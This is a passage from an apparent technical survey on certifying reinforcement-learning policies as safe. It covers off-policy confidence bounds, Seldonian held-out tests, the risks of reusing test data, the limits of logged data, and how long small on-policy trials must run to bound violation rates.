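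Other bounds need less data but stronger assumptions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds the highest value among all functions in a chosen class that fit the data well enough. The method needs no importance weights, but the bound is valid only if the class contains the true value function. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples the data and evaluates the policy in many learned models. This approach needs far less data than importance sampling, but the bounds are only approximate.

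### Testing on held-out data

A confidence bound also loses its guarantee if the designer tries many policies and keeps one that passes. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh avoid this by using one fifth of the log to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it once. The algorithm returns the candidate if its lower bound on performance is high enough, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the required level is at most δ.

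*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian. It notes that some problems may require an impractical amount of data. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms replace the strict bound with an approximate one, such as one based on a t-test.

On Mountain Car, the algorithms accepted an improved policy after 900 trajectories when using the strict bound, or after 400 with a more careful search for a candidate policy. With a bootstrap method, they needed as few as 50. They wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

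These error rates may not apply to costs. Weighted returns have a long upper tail, which makes a t-test's lower bound too conservative but its upper bound too low, as in the crash example, where the error rate was 37%. A designer who wants an upper bound on cost should therefore be more reluctant to use the approximate tests.

Reusing the test data also weakens the guarantee. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) recommends keeping the policy closer to the old one if it fails a held-out test. If the designer tests ten versions on the same data, each at δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting an unsafe policy can reach 50%. One remedy is a union bound, which *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes for a finite set of policies. With ten policies, each test would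 use δ = 0.005.

A policy accepted by a valid 95% test can be much less than 95% likely to be safe. Suppose 950 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and the test accepts 5% of these and half of the safe ones. It then accepts about 48 unsafe policies and 25 safe ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted policies are unsafe.

### Recent work on costs

Recent research has applied held-out tests to new kinds of safety constraints. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a language model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns no model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own output but can't regulate a policy that someone else trained.

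*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the training data instead of the policy. The method scores each logged trajectory for safety, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. It chooses the threshold using 200 trajectories labeled by whether they exceeded the cost limit. In the main experiments, it certifies with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe.

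The method could issue this certificate on only four of 15 tasks. In all four, the trained policies' average cost was well within the limit. The policies met the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, including some where the method could not certify the data. These costs were measured by running the policies, because the certificate doesn't bound the cost of the policy that imitates the data. Haroon and Fleming warn that when certificates are rare, the chance that a given certificate is wrong can exceed 10%.

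Keswani and colleagues also report costs measured in a simulator. These results show how well a training method works, but not whether its users could have identified a safe policy from the log alone.

In medicine, running an untested policy is rarely an option. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates, from a learned model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust method. A large disagreement among them reveals a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence because all four use the same records and the doubly robust method also uses FQE's predictions. If doctors relied on information missing from the records, all four could be wrong in the same direction.

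### Why some logs can't answer the question

Suppose the new policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Consider two possible worlds that are identical except that this action costs 0 in one and 100 in the other. Because the behaviour policy never takes the action, both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities.

Any test must then accept the policy with the same probability p in both worlds. It wrongly accepts the dangerous policy with probability p and wrongly rejects the safe one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 no matter how much data the log contains or which estimator is used. A designer can reduce both at once only by adding information, such as a physical model of the robot or a limit on how quickly cost can change with speed.

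If the action is rare rather than absent, and occurs in a fraction q of episodes, the designer needs about 3/q logged episodes for a 95% chance of observing it at least once. For a particular sequence of 20 choices, each between two equally likely actions, that is about three million episodes. If each sequence leads to a different state, FQE and DICE methods need the same amount of data. Le and colleagues cite a similar problem, the combination lock, in which FQE needs exponentially many samples.

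### Small trials with the new policy

When limited harm is acceptable, the designer can run the policy in a small trial to get evidence that the log can't provide. Each episode comes from the policy being evaluated, so the designer needs neither importance weights nor a cost model.

If a policy violates its safety requirement in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n independent episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 episodes without a violation, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate after n episodes without a violation is about 3/n.

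| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A longer trial gives a stricter limit but is harder to pass. Even a policy with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a required 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300 episodes. The designer could allow for this by planning a trial of 473 episodes that allows at most one violation, which also supports a 1% limit. The designer has to fix the length and passing rule in advance, because restarting after each failure gives an unsafe policy more chances to pass.

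A low violation rate doesn't necessarily mean a low expected cost. Suppose an episode can cost at most 1,000 and fewer than 1% of episodes are violations. If any cost at all counts as a violation, the expected cost is below 10. But if only an episode cost above 25 counts, the other episodes could each cost 25, and the expected cost could be almost 35, well over a limit of 25.

The designer can limit harm during the trial by running the new policy in a small share of episodes and the old policy in the rest. If the old policy has an average cost of 20 and the new one unexpectedly has an average cost of 120, using the new one in 1% of episodes raises the overall average only to 21. Stopping at the first violation limits the harm further. A policy that violates the requirement in 5% of episodes would run for 20 episodes on average before stopping.

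Off-policy estimates are still useful for deciding which policy to try first and for rejecting candidates that look dangerous in the logged data. Data from running the chosen policy can then improve later estimates. In Thomas and colleagues' Mountain Car experiments, collecting data from each improved policy gave a return of 0.7 to 0.86 after 200 trajectories, compared with about 0.6 when all 200 came from the original policy.

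The calculation assumes that trial episodes are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred drives on the same dry road provide little evidence about driving on ice. The count also applies only to the exact policy tested. If a human operator is ready to take over during the trial, the 300 episodes measure the policy and operator together. Removing the operator then changes the deployed policy, and the count must restart at zero unless the designer counted every intervention as a violation.
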